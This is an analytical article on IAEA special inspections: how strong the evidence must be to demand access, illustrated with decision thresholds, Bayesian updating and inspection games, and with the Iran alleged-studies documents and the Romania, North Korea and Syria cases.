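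Russia began to object in 2012. This surprised Rockwood, because Russia has no comprehensive safeguards agreement and had supported the earlier reforms. Some other governments shared its concerns and complained that the Secretariat had not defined terms such as "safeguards-relevant information" and was applying the concept without the Board's approval. Their fear of political judgements had some basis, because inspectors who tailor inspections to each country can treat two states with similar plants differently, perhaps partly because of a rival's intelligence.

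The IAEA replied that the concept created no new rights or obligations and that the agency would use only six "State-specific factors", all objective. Some clearly are, such as which agreement a state has signed and what nuclear plants it runs. A state's cooperation is harder to assess objectively because it includes how readily the state answers questions, and a government may refuse to answer a question it thinks is based on a forgery. The evaluation reviews also take place inside the Secretariat, so a suspected state must largely trust that they are rigorous.

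### The alleged-studies documents

Both problems arose over a collection of documents about Iran that the IAEA learned of in 2005 and called the "alleged studies". A member state provided the collection, which ran to more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. They described a project to make uranium salts, tests of high explosives, and work to fit a new payload into the nose of the Shahab 3 missile. *Iran Rejects Link to Weapons Work, IAEA Says*, in The New York Sun, quoted an unnamed senior IAEA official as saying that if the intelligence was genuine, most of the work was "most likely for nuclear weapons".

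The origin of the documents was never clear. According to Common Dreams (2008), American intelligence acquired them in 2004, mostly as electronic files allegedly stolen from an Iranian researcher's laptop. In Common Dreams (2009), an official acknowledged that the laptop story had been "walked back". In the newer version, German intelligence had recruited an Iranian, who was later arrested, and his wife had smuggled the files out. Both articles are hostile to the documents. The change of story left outsiders with no reliable account of who had handled the files, but it doesn't prove forgery, since an intelligence service may well put out a false story to protect an agent.

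The IAEA showed Iran some of the material between February and May 2008. Iran answered with a 117-page assessment that confirmed the names of some people, places and organisations but dismissed the allegations as based on forged documents and fabricated data. *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (Common Dreams, 2009) reported that Iran had produced the original of a letter, which lacked the handwritten notes on the IAEA's copy. According to the 2008 account, the United States withheld a copy from Iran because the handwriting could identify its author.

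Iran also objected to how it had to defend itself. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, complained in DefenceTalk that Iran had seen only "unauthenticated copies". According to International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*, he later wrote to the Director General that the United States had supplied no originals because it had only forgeries. An Iranian statement on Iran Watch, *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, blamed American pressure for the IAEA's failure to hand over the documents, which its work plan with Iran required it to do.

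The Director General partly agreed. In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, he called on the states that had supplied the documents to let the IAEA share them with Iran. He also told Iran to explain which parts were accurate and to back up its answers with records and access to people. This divided the burden fairly, because Iran couldn't test the authenticity of a file it didn't have, but it could find out whether a workshop named in it existed and what the workshop made.

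In 2011, the IAEA explained why it believed the documents. It had questioned the state that supplied them about its forensic tests and its underlying sources. More than ten other states had provided information, including financial records and details of individuals' travel. The IAEA had also studied satellite images and publications, and had interviewed people involved, among them a leading figure in the smuggling network that had sold Iran centrifuge technology. The IAEA found the evidence "overall, credible" because it was consistent in technical content, people and organisations, and dates.

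Some of this evidence was weaker than it sounds, because ten governments are ten separate sources only if each learned of the matter independently, and intelligence services trade information. Most of the detail about the suspected weapons programme still came from the original collection. In May 2008 the IAEA could not show Iran any connection between the uranium project and the missile work. It later saw documents that made this connection. They may have been genuine, but evidence that neatly fills a gap after the gap has become known needs particularly careful checking.

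ElBaradei had doubts about a later document, which described a four-year programme to develop a neutron initiator, the part that starts a bomb's chain reaction. In Global Issues' *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014), Kelley recalls ElBaradei objecting that the document had no chain of custody, identifiable source or official markings.

In 2015, the IAEA asked to see three workshops where, according to the documents, technicians had made parts for the missile project. Iran showed it videos of all three, and inspectors visited the two that were still operating. The buildings and their capabilities matched the descriptions. That makes it less likely that the documents were entirely invented, although someone who knew the workshops could still have made up the work described there. By then, the IAEA had received nothing since 2011 beyond the original documents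 about preparations for a nuclear test or the warhead's firing system. It also found that the process described for making uranium salts was technically flawed and worse than what Iran's declared programme already had. Either a forger or a small, isolated team might have made such mistakes.

The IAEA concluded in its final assessment that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, and that the work never got beyond feasibility and scientific studies and some relevant technical skills. Scholars quoted in FDD's *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019) thought this assessment understated the programme, based on an archive that Israel took from Tehran in 2018.

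Full disclosure to Iran might have exposed an agent or his family, and it would have made other governments less willing to help. It would also have shown Iran what inspectors didn't know. OODA Loop's *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records to Evade Nuclear Probes* (2022) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Iran obtained confidential IAEA records and passed them to senior officials, who could then prepare cover stories and falsify records. But the IAEA can often ask a question without revealing the document behind it. A request to visit a workshop reveals an address, and the answer doesn't depend on whether Iran accepts a particular letter as genuine.

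### One source or two?

Before the IAEA treats a second report as confirmation of the first, its evaluators should be able to answer these questions:

- **Who made the original observation?** Trace each report back to a person, camera or instrument. Two governments relaying the same agent's story are one source. If a government won't reveal enough to settle the point, count its report as a possible repeat.
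- **Could one report have drawn on the other?** Compare their dates, wording and mistakes. A shared error is often a sign of copying.
- **Has the IAEA collected anything itself?** Its own sample or a newly acquired image is better confirmation than another document from the same supplier.
- **Could the check have gone the other way?** Inspectors who visit a named workshop might find that it doesn't exist. Two vague accounts can be "consistent" whatever the truth is.
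- **Does the second report confirm the incriminating part?** Correct names and addresses show that an author knew the people and places, but they leave open what work went on there.
- **Who has handled the evidence?** Look for the original file or sample and a record of everyone who has held it. If there is none, ask what independent test could make up for that.
- **Has the state had a fair chance to answer?** Give it enough detail to respond, and test its explanation as hard as the accusation.
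- **What remains if one item turns out to be wrong?** Remove that item and everything that depends on it, then see whether there is still a reason to ask for access.

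## Working out how strong the evidence must be

The IAEA's rules describe the doubt that justifies a visit in words such as "question" and "not adequate", and the IAEA publishes no probability for these terms. For checking declared material, its safeguards glossary lists common detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90% for inspectors who sample a stock of nuclear items, and gives 1% as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate in nuclear accounting, but the glossary's entry on special inspections contains no such figure.

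Reasoning with numbers is still worth trying because it shows which disagreements about a case affect the decision. The numbers in the following examples are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and a government could reasonably choose others.

### Weighing a mistaken demand against a missed violation

Suppose the IAEA suspects a building and must decide whether to demand access. The decision depends on four quantities:

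- *p* is the probability that the building hides a violation.
- *C* is the cost of a mistaken demand, such as exposed secrets, a resentful government and less trust in the next request.
- *B* is the benefit of exposing a real violation.
- *d* is the chance that the visit finds a violation if there is one.

The site is innocent with probability 1 − *p*, and the demand then costs *C*. With probability *p* there is a violation, and the demand brings an expected benefit of *dB*. The demand is worth making if

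*p* × *dB* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *dB*).

Let *C* be 1, so that *B* is measured in mistaken demands. If exposing a violation is worth 20 mistaken demands and the visit has an even chance of success, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Ten out of eleven demands made at that threshold would be mistaken. The threshold is this low because the example assumes that a hidden weapons plant is much worse than a wasted visit. Someone who thought the two equally bad would set *B* at 1 and want a probability of at least 67%.

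Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer, who proposed it almost fifty years earlier. They argue that it was never widely adopted because doctors first had to quantify how bad each outcome would be. They propose starting instead from the probability of illness, *p*. Treatment is then justified if withholding it from a patient who needs it would be at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as giving it needlessly. In their example, a woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing them. To justify treatment, leaving her untreated would have to be about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They doubt that it is that bad, so they would wait rather than treat her.

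If an inspector puts the chance of a violation at 5%, demanding access is justified only if the expected benefit of visiting a site with a violation is at least 19 times the harm of a mistaken demand. If the visit has an even chance of success, exposing a violation would have to do at least 38 times as much good as a mistaken demand does harm. Board members who could never agree on how much harm a hidden enrichment plant would do might still agree on whether it is worse than 38 mistaken demands.

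The threshold also depends on what the IAEA or the Security Council wants to do. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* points out that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. If a letter asking for an explanation does a twentieth as much harm as a mistaken demand for access, and *B* and *d* stay the same, a probability of 0.5% is enough to send it. If sanctions on an innocent country do 30 times as much harm as a mistaken demand, imposing them requires a probability of 75%. The same evidence could therefore easily justify a visit but fall far short of justifying sanctions.

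### How delay raises the threshold

A state that has time to empty a building lowers the chance that inspectors will find anything. With *C* at 1 and *B* at 20, the threshold changes as follows:

| Chance that the visit finds a real violation (*d*) | Probability needed to demand access |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 25% | 17% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 50% |

Perversely, a state can therefore make a demand harder to justify by obstructing it. The obstruction is some evidence of a violation and should raise *p*, but perhaps not by much, because a state protecting a missile factory would stall too. How fast *d* falls depends on what inspectors are looking for, because uranium particles can survive for years but a state can truck a machine away overnight.

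Waiting for better evidence can therefore weaken the case for a visit. Suppose the IAEA puts the probability of a violation at 10% when *d* is 50%, which is just enough to justify a demand. The IAEA waits for another report, which raises the probability to 15%. By then, *d* has fallen to 25% and the threshold has risen to 17%, so a demand is no longer justified despite the stronger evidence.

The formula also leaves out the harm a visit may do if it misses a real violation and falsely reassures everyone. If that harm is set at 5, the threshold at an even chance of success rises from 9% to about 12%. If the chance of success is only 20%, the expected harm from false reassurance cancels the expected benefit of exposing a violation, and the visit isn't worth making at any level of suspicion. Inspectors who arrive that late would do better to ask for records or interviews.

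### Adding up the evidence

The usual way to estimate *p* is to start with a prior, the probability of a violation based on what was known before the new evidence, and adjust it according to how much more likely that evidence is if there is a violation than if there isn't. The arithmetic is simplest using odds.

1. A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99.
2. A report arrives that is ten times likelier if there is a violation. The odds become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.
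3. A second report arrives, equally strong and from an independent source. The odds become 100 to 99, or about 50%.

If both reports came from the same source, the second adds no evidence and the probability stays at about 9%. That is almost exactly the threshold in the basic example, so the IAEA would be unsure whether to act. Two independent reports would justify demanding access even if delay had cut the chance of success to 10%.

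Evaluators often can't tell whether a second report is a copy of the first, even after comparing dates, wording and mistakes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is, and that an independent source would report a violation half the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. Together, the two reports give a probability of about 13% that there is a violation. The 50% chance of copying removes much more than half of the second report's value, because a copy would agree with the first report whether or not it was true.

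The prior matters as much as the reports. Two independent reports raise a prior of 0.1% to about 9%, and a prior of 5% to 84%. A government under suspicion will reasonably want to know where the prior came from. A prior based on a state's past reporting failures is defensible, but one based on its alliances is a political judgement.

Inspectors should apply the same arithmetic to a visit that finds nothing. If they thought a violation was 50% likely, and the visit would have had an even chance of finding it, a clean result lowers the probability to about 33%. That is still well above the original threshold, but a second visit to the same rooms would probably miss whatever the first one missed.

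### Searching a thousand places

Updating is harder when suspicion comes from a broad search instead of a lead about a particular building. Suppose analysts screen 1,000 places, one of which hides a violation, using a method that flags a real violation 95% of the time and an innocent place 1% of the time. They can expect about ten false alarms and, most likely, one correct alarm. A flagged place therefore has only about a 9% chance of hiding the violation, though someone told that the method was "95% reliable" might well assume 95%.

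Making the method more sensitive hardly helps. Even if the method never missed a violation, the figure would still be about 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the figure to about 49%.

A second check can achieve much the same result. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a proposal for finding nuclear warheads in orbit, sets the false-alarm rate at 0.1% and estimates at most about ten false alarms. An inspecting craft would examine each flagged object again, from closer up or with a higher dose of radiation. On the ground, the second check could be a new satellite image or a letter to the state. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, a site flagged twice would have about a 90% chance of being the real violation. However, nearly one real violation in ten would escape at least one of the checks.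 It is also doubtful that the errors would be independent, because a warehouse with unusual ventilation will look odd in both satellite images.

### Violators who adapt

The reasoning so far overlooks that a suspected state, unlike a disease, can find out what inspectors look for and change its behaviour. Researchers study this problem with inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines these as mathematical models of an inspector checking a party that may have an incentive to break its obligations. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) stresses that a party hiding illegal acts can manipulate the data the inspector relies on.

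A good screening method can become much less useful if violators learn to avoid the signs it relies on. If it catches 20% of violators instead of 95%, a flagged place in the example above is only about 2% likely to be the violator. Accusers can adapt too. If the IAEA announced that two reports were enough to compel access, a hostile government would know that it needed to forge two.

Inspection can also deter violations. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) calculate when it does so in a simple case. An inspector can visit a declared plant once during the year, at the end of the first, second or third quarter. A full check at the end of the year catches any remaining violation. The operator gains a fixed amount for each quarter a violation goes undetected and incurs a penalty when it is discovered. Both sides fix their plans in advance.

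If the inspector always came at mid-year, the operator could start cheating in January, or just after the visit, and go undetected for two quarters. The inspector does slightly better by choosing the date at random, giving the three dates probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The operator can then expect to go undetected for at most 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months, whenever he starts. He will obey the rules if the penalty is more than 11/6 times his gain per quarter. The inspector doesn't need to know the penalty or the gain to choose the schedule, since the same probabilities are optimal whether or not they deter the operator. This is useful because, as Avenhaus and Krieger admit, inspectors can often estimate these values only very roughly or not at all.

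The result assumes that the visit never misses a violation and never raises a false alarm. If it misses half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed about 2.7 times the quarterly gain. The check at the end of the year is a bigger problem for undeclared sites, because nothing guarantees that anyone will ever discover a hidden plant, so the figure of 11/6 doesn't apply to them. The penalty still matters, and inspections that would deter other states may not deter one that expects a friendly state to veto penalties in the Security Council.

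The threat also has to be credible. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes a related model in which the inspector has a limited number of visits and publicly commits to a random schedule. The other side obeys the rules while any visits remain, then cheats at every opportunity once they run out. This model too assumes that a visit always catches a violation in progress. If everyone expects the IAEA never to use its right to special inspections, a state deciding whether to cheat is in much the same position as if the inspector had no visits left.

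The basic formula can include deterrence. Let *D* be the value of showing other states that the IAEA will act, which it gains whatever the visit finds. A demand also has a cost *K*, because it reveals what the inspector knows. Naming one building tells the state which secret has leaked and perhaps who leaked it, and suggests that its other buildings are still safe. The threshold becomes

*p* > (*C* + *K* − *D*) / (*C* + *dB*).

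In the basic example, a deterrent value of 0.5 would on its own lower the threshold from 9% to about 5%. A harm of 1 from revealing information would on its own raise it from 9% to 18%. Inspectors can reduce that harm by asking to see several places at once, but then they have to count the intrusion at the innocent ones.

Calculation alone cannot settle these values. Avenhaus and Krieger recall a dispute at the IAEA over whether a single detection probability could serve for states with different incentives to cheat. Carl Bennett, an American statistician, said that the administrators who wanted a single probability were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". A single evidence threshold for every state would be open to the same criticism, because the harm from a mistaken demand and the benefit of exposing a violation also differ between states.

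## Deciding whether to demand a special inspection: Romania, North Korea and Syria

By 2010 the IAEA had attempted only two special inspections. Romania requested the first in 1992, and North Korea refused the second in 1993. The IAEA never demanded one in Syria, although Israel had bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007 and the Syrian government was keeping inspectors away from other places. In *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, Heinonen (2010), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, called for one. He thought the agency's reluctance to use the procedure was damaging its authority.

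### Romania's request

On 29 April 1992 Romania sent the IAEA a special report and asked for a special inspection. Its new government had discovered that researchers under the communist regime had carried out undeclared reprocessing experiments. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992) includes a letter from Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, reporting that inspectors had confirmed the experiments took place in December 1985 and separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. A bomb needs several kilograms, tens of thousands of times as much.

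The IAEA didn't have to decide whether it had enough evidence, because Romania's special report was a ground for the inspection under paragraph 73(a). It didn't have to negotiate access either. Blix gave the Board the results on 17 June, seven weeks after the request. (Heinonen puts the request in May and the results in September, but Blix wrote his letter on 2 July.) The Board noted the non-compliance, said it was satisfied that Romania had corrected it, and thanked the government for coming forward. It then reported the case to the Security Council and the General Assembly for information only.

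The breach was small and the people responsible for it had lost power, so the new government risked little by reporting it. The case is therefore a poor guide to cases where the suspected government is still in power.

### Two gloves that did not match

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months, but the agreement did not enter into force until 10 April 1992. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) recounts that the country's initial report, submitted on 4 May, contained some surprises. Besides a small research reactor that the IAEA already inspected, it listed a working 5-megawatt reactor at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre, two much larger ones under construction, and a "Radiochemical Laboratory" that was really a reprocessing plant. The smaller of the two unfinished reactors could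 have produced 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

North Korea also showed inspectors just under 100 grams of plutonium. It said that technicians had extracted this from damaged fuel rods in a single reprocessing campaign in 1990, and that it had otherwise separated only a few grams, in an experiment in the 1970s. When Blix visited in May and asked whether the country had run a pilot plant in between, officials told him that it had gone straight from the experiment to the huge new building.

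Inspectors could test this story because reprocessing leaves a trace of plutonium behind in liquid waste. If the waste and the extracted plutonium came from the same batch of fuel, the plutonium in each should contain the same mix of isotopes, and that mix should fit the time the fuel spent in the reactor. By July 1992 the IAEA's analysis was showing that neither condition held. Blix set out the main discrepancies in a briefing to the Security Council that the IAEA (1993) later published:

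- The isotopes in the waste indicated that some plutonium existed that North Korea had not declared.
- The isotopes in the declared plutonium indicated that there was waste that inspectors had not seen.
- The results suggested several reprocessing campaigns, not one.

Blix compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves that don't match. The mismatch suggested that there was other plutonium that matched the declared waste, and other waste that matched the declared plutonium.

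North Korea had helped produce this evidence. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, former IAEA officials recall that North Korea let inspectors wipe surfaces in the reprocessing plant, though it was not then obliged to. Inspectors had only just acquired the technique through their work in Iraq, and the North Koreans apparently didn't realise how much it could reveal.

The samples showed that some plutonium was missing from the declaration, but not whether the amount was a few grams, which might be left over from a laboratory experiment, or several kilograms, which might be enough for a bomb. To find out, the IAEA needed to sample the missing waste.

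### From an invitation to a demand

The IAEA first tried the least formal route, which was to accept North Korea's invitation for its officials to see any site they liked, whether or not the initial report listed it. The IAEA asked to see two places at Nyongbyon that it believed were connected with nuclear waste, and its officials made brief visits on 11 and 14 September 1992. The first place had nothing to do with nuclear work, so the IAEA dropped it. The army controlled the second, which looked like a one-storey building. The visitors saw some military equipment there but no nuclear equipment.

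Satellite images taken during construction, however, showed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, whose layout strongly suggested a store for nuclear waste. Images from the autumn of 1992 showed a second site being covered with earth. The road to it was gone, and there were now trees and shrubs on top. This site closely resembled a waste store at Tuwaitha in Iraq that inspectors knew well. Fischer says the United States supplied the images.

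Waste was a good thing to look for because it is hard to hide. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. A government would have had trouble emptying a waste store before inspectors arrived, so a delayed inspection was less damaging than usual.

When Blix met North Korea's atomic energy minister, Choi, in Vienna on 30 November, he asked for officials to return to the building and take samples from below ground. He still presented this as a visit under the invitation, because he thought it would be less dramatic than a special inspection. The North Koreans said taking samples would not be "normal" on such a visit, but they didn't refuse. On 22 December Blix assured them in a cable that the IAEA was interested only in the purpose and use of the space under the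 floor.

No positive answer came, and on 9 January 1993 Blix raised the articles on special inspections for the first time. Senior IAEA officials went to Pyongyang from 20 to 22 January and named the second site as well. North Korea objected that both sites were military and had no nuclear purpose, and that the IAEA had used information from a third party. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the team replied that its own samples and North Korea's own statements had cast doubt on the initial report, so it couldn't ignore what it knew about the two sites.

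This was a good answer because the samples had exposed a gap in the state's own account before the images came. The images only helped the IAEA decide where to look for the explanation. If they had come first, the IAEA would have been relying on a hostile government's interpretation of a building, and half of the places it had asked to see in September had turned out to be harmless.

An inspection team spent nearly two more weeks in North Korea discussing the discrepancies without resolving them. On 9 February, seven months after the discrepancies first appeared, Blix formally requested a special inspection under paragraph 73(b). He asked for operating and waste records and for permission to take samples at the two sites, and he attached a list of the main inconsistencies. He argued that North Korea's information was inadequate to confirm what nuclear material it had, but did not allege that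 it was building a bomb.

### The Board's decisions

North Korea sent Choi and a group of experts to Vienna for talks on 20 and 21 February. They supplied some data about the reactor but didn't resolve the inconsistencies or offer access. The Board then met in private because much of the evidence was confidential. IAEA staff described the discrepancies to the members and showed them the satellite images, including the waste site before and after it was covered with soil and trees. One of the officials in the PNNL discussion remembers this as the first time the Board had heard such a presentation about a particular state. He thinks the images were enough to win the Board's approval.

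Events then moved quickly:

- 25 February: the Board decided without a vote that access to the records and both sites was "essential and urgent", the wording of paragraph 18. It asked Blix to report again within a month. (Fischer writes that North Korea had three months to comply, but the IAEA's own report mentions only the one-month limit.)
- 10 March: North Korea declined to consider an inspection team for the time being. It cited Team Spirit, a joint exercise by American and South Korean forces, and a "state of semi-war".
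- 12 March: North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the NPT. Blix answered that its safeguards agreement stayed in force until the withdrawal took effect, three months after notice.
- 18 March: the Board confirmed this, again without a vote, and repeated that access was essential and urgent.
- 19 March: Blix warned North Korea that he would have to report non-compliance if it didn't give access by the end of the month. He offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, provided that inspectors could still take samples.
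- 30 March: North Korea said that it was ready to consult about its safeguards agreement, but not about special inspections.
- 1 April: the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. It also found under paragraph 19 that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons, and it reported both findings to the Security Council.

The technical evidence had barely changed since 9 February. North Korea's refusals had given the Board its grounds, and Blix's report to the Board on 31 March listed the articles North Korea was breaching by denying access. The Board never had to decide how much plutonium was missing, and nobody outside North Korea could have told it. Blix claimed only "prima facie evidence" that the sites were relevant, meaning evidence strong enough to require an answer.

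### What the demand achieved

The demand for a special inspection did not get inspectors into either North Korean site. On 11 May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, by 13 votes to none with China and Pakistan abstaining, but it imposed no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT on 11 June, a day before it was due to take effect, but still refused to discuss the two sites. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993), North Korean officials at a meeting in Pyongyang that September demanded an apology for the inspection request, which they said had rested on "false information from the third country". They also wanted the Board to rescind its resolutions.

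The IAEA then lost its best alternative source of evidence. Fuel rods show how long they have been in a reactor, and by examining them in the right order, inspectors could have worked out whether the fuel in the 5-megawatt reactor was the original load, as North Korea claimed. If it wasn't, the earlier load might have supplied undeclared plutonium. In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the fuel in a way that made this analysis virtually impossible. On 10 June the Board suspended technical assistance other than medical aid, and three days later North Korea left the IAEA. When the United States proposed sanctions, North Korea repeated its warning that sanctions would mean war.

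The former US president Jimmy Carter defused the crisis by visiting Pyongyang. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium plants in return for two modern power reactors, fuel oil and better relations with Washington. Inspectors could monitor the freeze but could not visit the two waste sites until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, which Fischer expected to take at least five to seven years. The agreement broke down before then, in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. According to an IAEA fact sheet, the agency was never able to verify North Korea's initial report. North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009.

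Fischer still found some benefits. The Board had backed the Director General within four days of opening its meeting, accepted the use of national intelligence, and shown it was prepared to send a case to the Security Council. The freeze also stopped North Korea from making more plutonium at its known plants for about eight years. The demand for an inspection set off the crisis that led to the freeze, but American offers and threats contributed much more to the final bargain. In effect, the United States accepted uncertainty about the plutonium already separated to prevent the separation of more.

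The demand also had serious consequences, including North Korea's notice of withdrawal from the NPT and a real danger of war. Fischer concluded that the procedure had proved "very confrontational". Better evidence would probably not have helped, because the Board was already convinced and North Korea objected to any inspection of the sites, however strong the grounds for it.

### A bombed building in Syria

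In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Israel said it was a secret reactor near completion, while the Syrian government said, according to The Jerusalem Post, that it was part of a conventional military base. The IAEA opened an investigation in 2008. According to The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria’s Proliferation Past*, President Bashar al-Assad's government allowed inspectors to visit the site only once, that year.

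Inspectors found uranium particles, which were hard to explain at an ordinary military base. Satellite images and information about Syria's purchases also suggested that the building might have been a reactor. Heinonen points out that no NPT member in the IAEA had ever been known to build a plutonium-producing reactor on that scale without reporting it. Syria denied inspectors access to relevant documents, equipment and people, and to other locations they suspected were linked to the site.

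The evidence against Syria resembled the evidence against North Korea but was less precise. In both countries, the IAEA's own samples conflicted with the government's account, and outside information suggested where to look next. Unlike North Korea's mismatched plutonium and waste, the Syrian particles didn't imply a particular stock of missing material. The building was also gone, so inspectors couldn't settle the matter by inspecting it.

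In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. AFP (2026) adds that the agency had information suggesting North Korea helped build it. The Board found Syria in non-compliance that year and reported it to the Security Council, without a special inspection or a demand for one. The referral didn't persuade Assad's government to cooperate. In *Syria*, Britain's representative Farrey (2026) described the period that followed as "many years in which meaningful cooperation was absent".

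Late in that period Syria allowed some access. In 2024 inspectors took environmental samples at three of the suspected locations, including one at Marj as-Sultan while Assad was still in power, according to The Algemeiner. One location, which inspectors had been unable to reach for years, yielded valuable evidence. Shetty (2025) reports that the samples from it contained a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. Some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making nuclear fuel.

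### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, granted the IAEA unrestricted access, although his government had no information that could explain the particles. On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the IAEA about a previously undisclosed site that might hold nuclear material, and invited inspectors to examine it. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Israel had been warning of new air strikes, so the government may have had motives besides openness for disclosing the site.

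The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, visited the site outside Damascus in August with a group of senior inspectors. They had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material, and found boxes scattered everywhere, according to Liechtenstein (2026) in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. The IAEA confirmed that the site held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Murphy (2026) writes in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* that 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods. Al-Monitor (2026) describes the rest as scrap and waste, and reports that inspectors found nothing at two other places they visited on 19 August.

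Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that the inspectors also saw a large store of graphite connected with the old programme. At Dair Alzour itself, Syrian excavators had uncovered cooling infrastructure that the IAEA considered consistent with a reactor. In its report of 1 September, the IAEA found that Assad's government had failed to declare three facilities: a reactor under construction, a plant that made its fuel, and the place where the fuel was stored.

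News reports differ on how certain the IAEA now is about the building. According to Murphy's first article, the report confirms that it was a reactor, but *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) gives the old wording, "very likely". The firmer version fits the findings better, since the IAEA now has tonnes of fuel as well as the remains of a cooling system, and the report lists the reactor among what Syria should have declared. The reactor's purpose is less certain. In *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026), Grossi calls the design very efficient for producing weapons material but insists that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged".

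On 9 September the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. IAEA cameras now monitor the uranium, which will stay in Syria. Nobody has yet explained publicly where it came from, and Grossi said the Board had not asked him to look further into the alleged North Korean connection.

### Should the IAEA have demanded access in Syria?

In November 2010, after inspectors had spent more than two years trying to get answers from Syria, Heinonen argued that the IAEA should use a special inspection when it reaches an impasse. It could have done so in South Korea and Libya, which had also failed to report nuclear activities, but it did not need to because both governments, unlike Syria, gave inspectors the access and information they wanted. Heinonen read the Board's phrase "rare occasions" as a prediction, not a limit, since most states meet their obligations. He also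 pointed out that the NPT's wording, "preventing" diversion to weapons, requires timely warning. He wanted inspectors to go to Dair Alzour and any related locations.

The wording of paragraph 73(b) allowed a special inspection in Syria. The IAEA could identify a specific gap in its information, because Syria had not adequately explained the uranium at a supposedly conventional military base. It could also name places where inspectors might learn more.

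The arguments against demanding a special inspection in Syria mostly concern the likely consequences. Syria would probably have refused, as North Korea had. Former IAEA officials in the PNNL discussion recall that staff had been reluctant to use special inspections even before 1993, because any state singled out for one would appear to be under suspicion. After 1993 they also had the example of North Korea, which had responded to a demand by giving notice that it would leave the NPT. If Syria had done the same, the IAEA could have lost its routine access there too.

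But the IAEA had less to lose in Syria. North Korea had a working reactor, a reprocessing plant and two large reactors under construction, and inspectors badly wanted to keep monitoring them all. Syria's only declared reactor was a small research reactor supplied by China. A refusal would also have been useful to the Board. North Korea's refusal led to a non-compliance finding seven weeks after the formal demand, whereas the Syrian investigation took about three years to reach the same point. A demand in 2008 or 2009 might have brought that finding forward, though nothing that happened later suggests an earlier referral would have changed Assad's mind.

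A Director General also had to consider whether the Board would support him if Syria refused. Some governments saw the Israeli raid as the more serious offence. In *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna recalled that for more than a decade Iran's first point on Syria had been to condemn the attack. Governments that agreed with Iran could object to putting more pressure on the country that had been bombed while Israel faced no penalty. If the Board had declined to back a special inspection, other suspected states could have cited its decision. That risk was real, but suspected states usually have supporters, so the same reasoning could justify never using the power.

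Doubts about the information were a weaker reason to wait. The images and purchasing records might have been misleading, and even well-informed governments get details wrong. The Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* notes that in August 2026 American officials told Axios the newly disclosed material was yellowcake, a refined ore. Inspectors found uranium metal instead. The officials were still right that the material was there, and a visit was the way to find out what kind it was. By 2010 the IAEA also had its own evidence, uranium particles from the site, which didn't depend on what any government had told it.

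The destruction of the building made demanding a special inspection less promising, though not pointless. The excavation in 2026 showed that identifiable parts of the cooling system had survived underground for almost 19 years. But exposing them required digging equipment and a cooperative government, and inspectors on a short visit in 2010 would probably have seen only the surface. The particles collected in 2024 suggest that the related locations offered a better chance of finding evidence. A special inspection in 2010 might have found further traces of undeclared uranium work there, but it would probably have missed the 73 tonnes of fuel, because the IAEA learned of the store only from Syria's letter in 2026.

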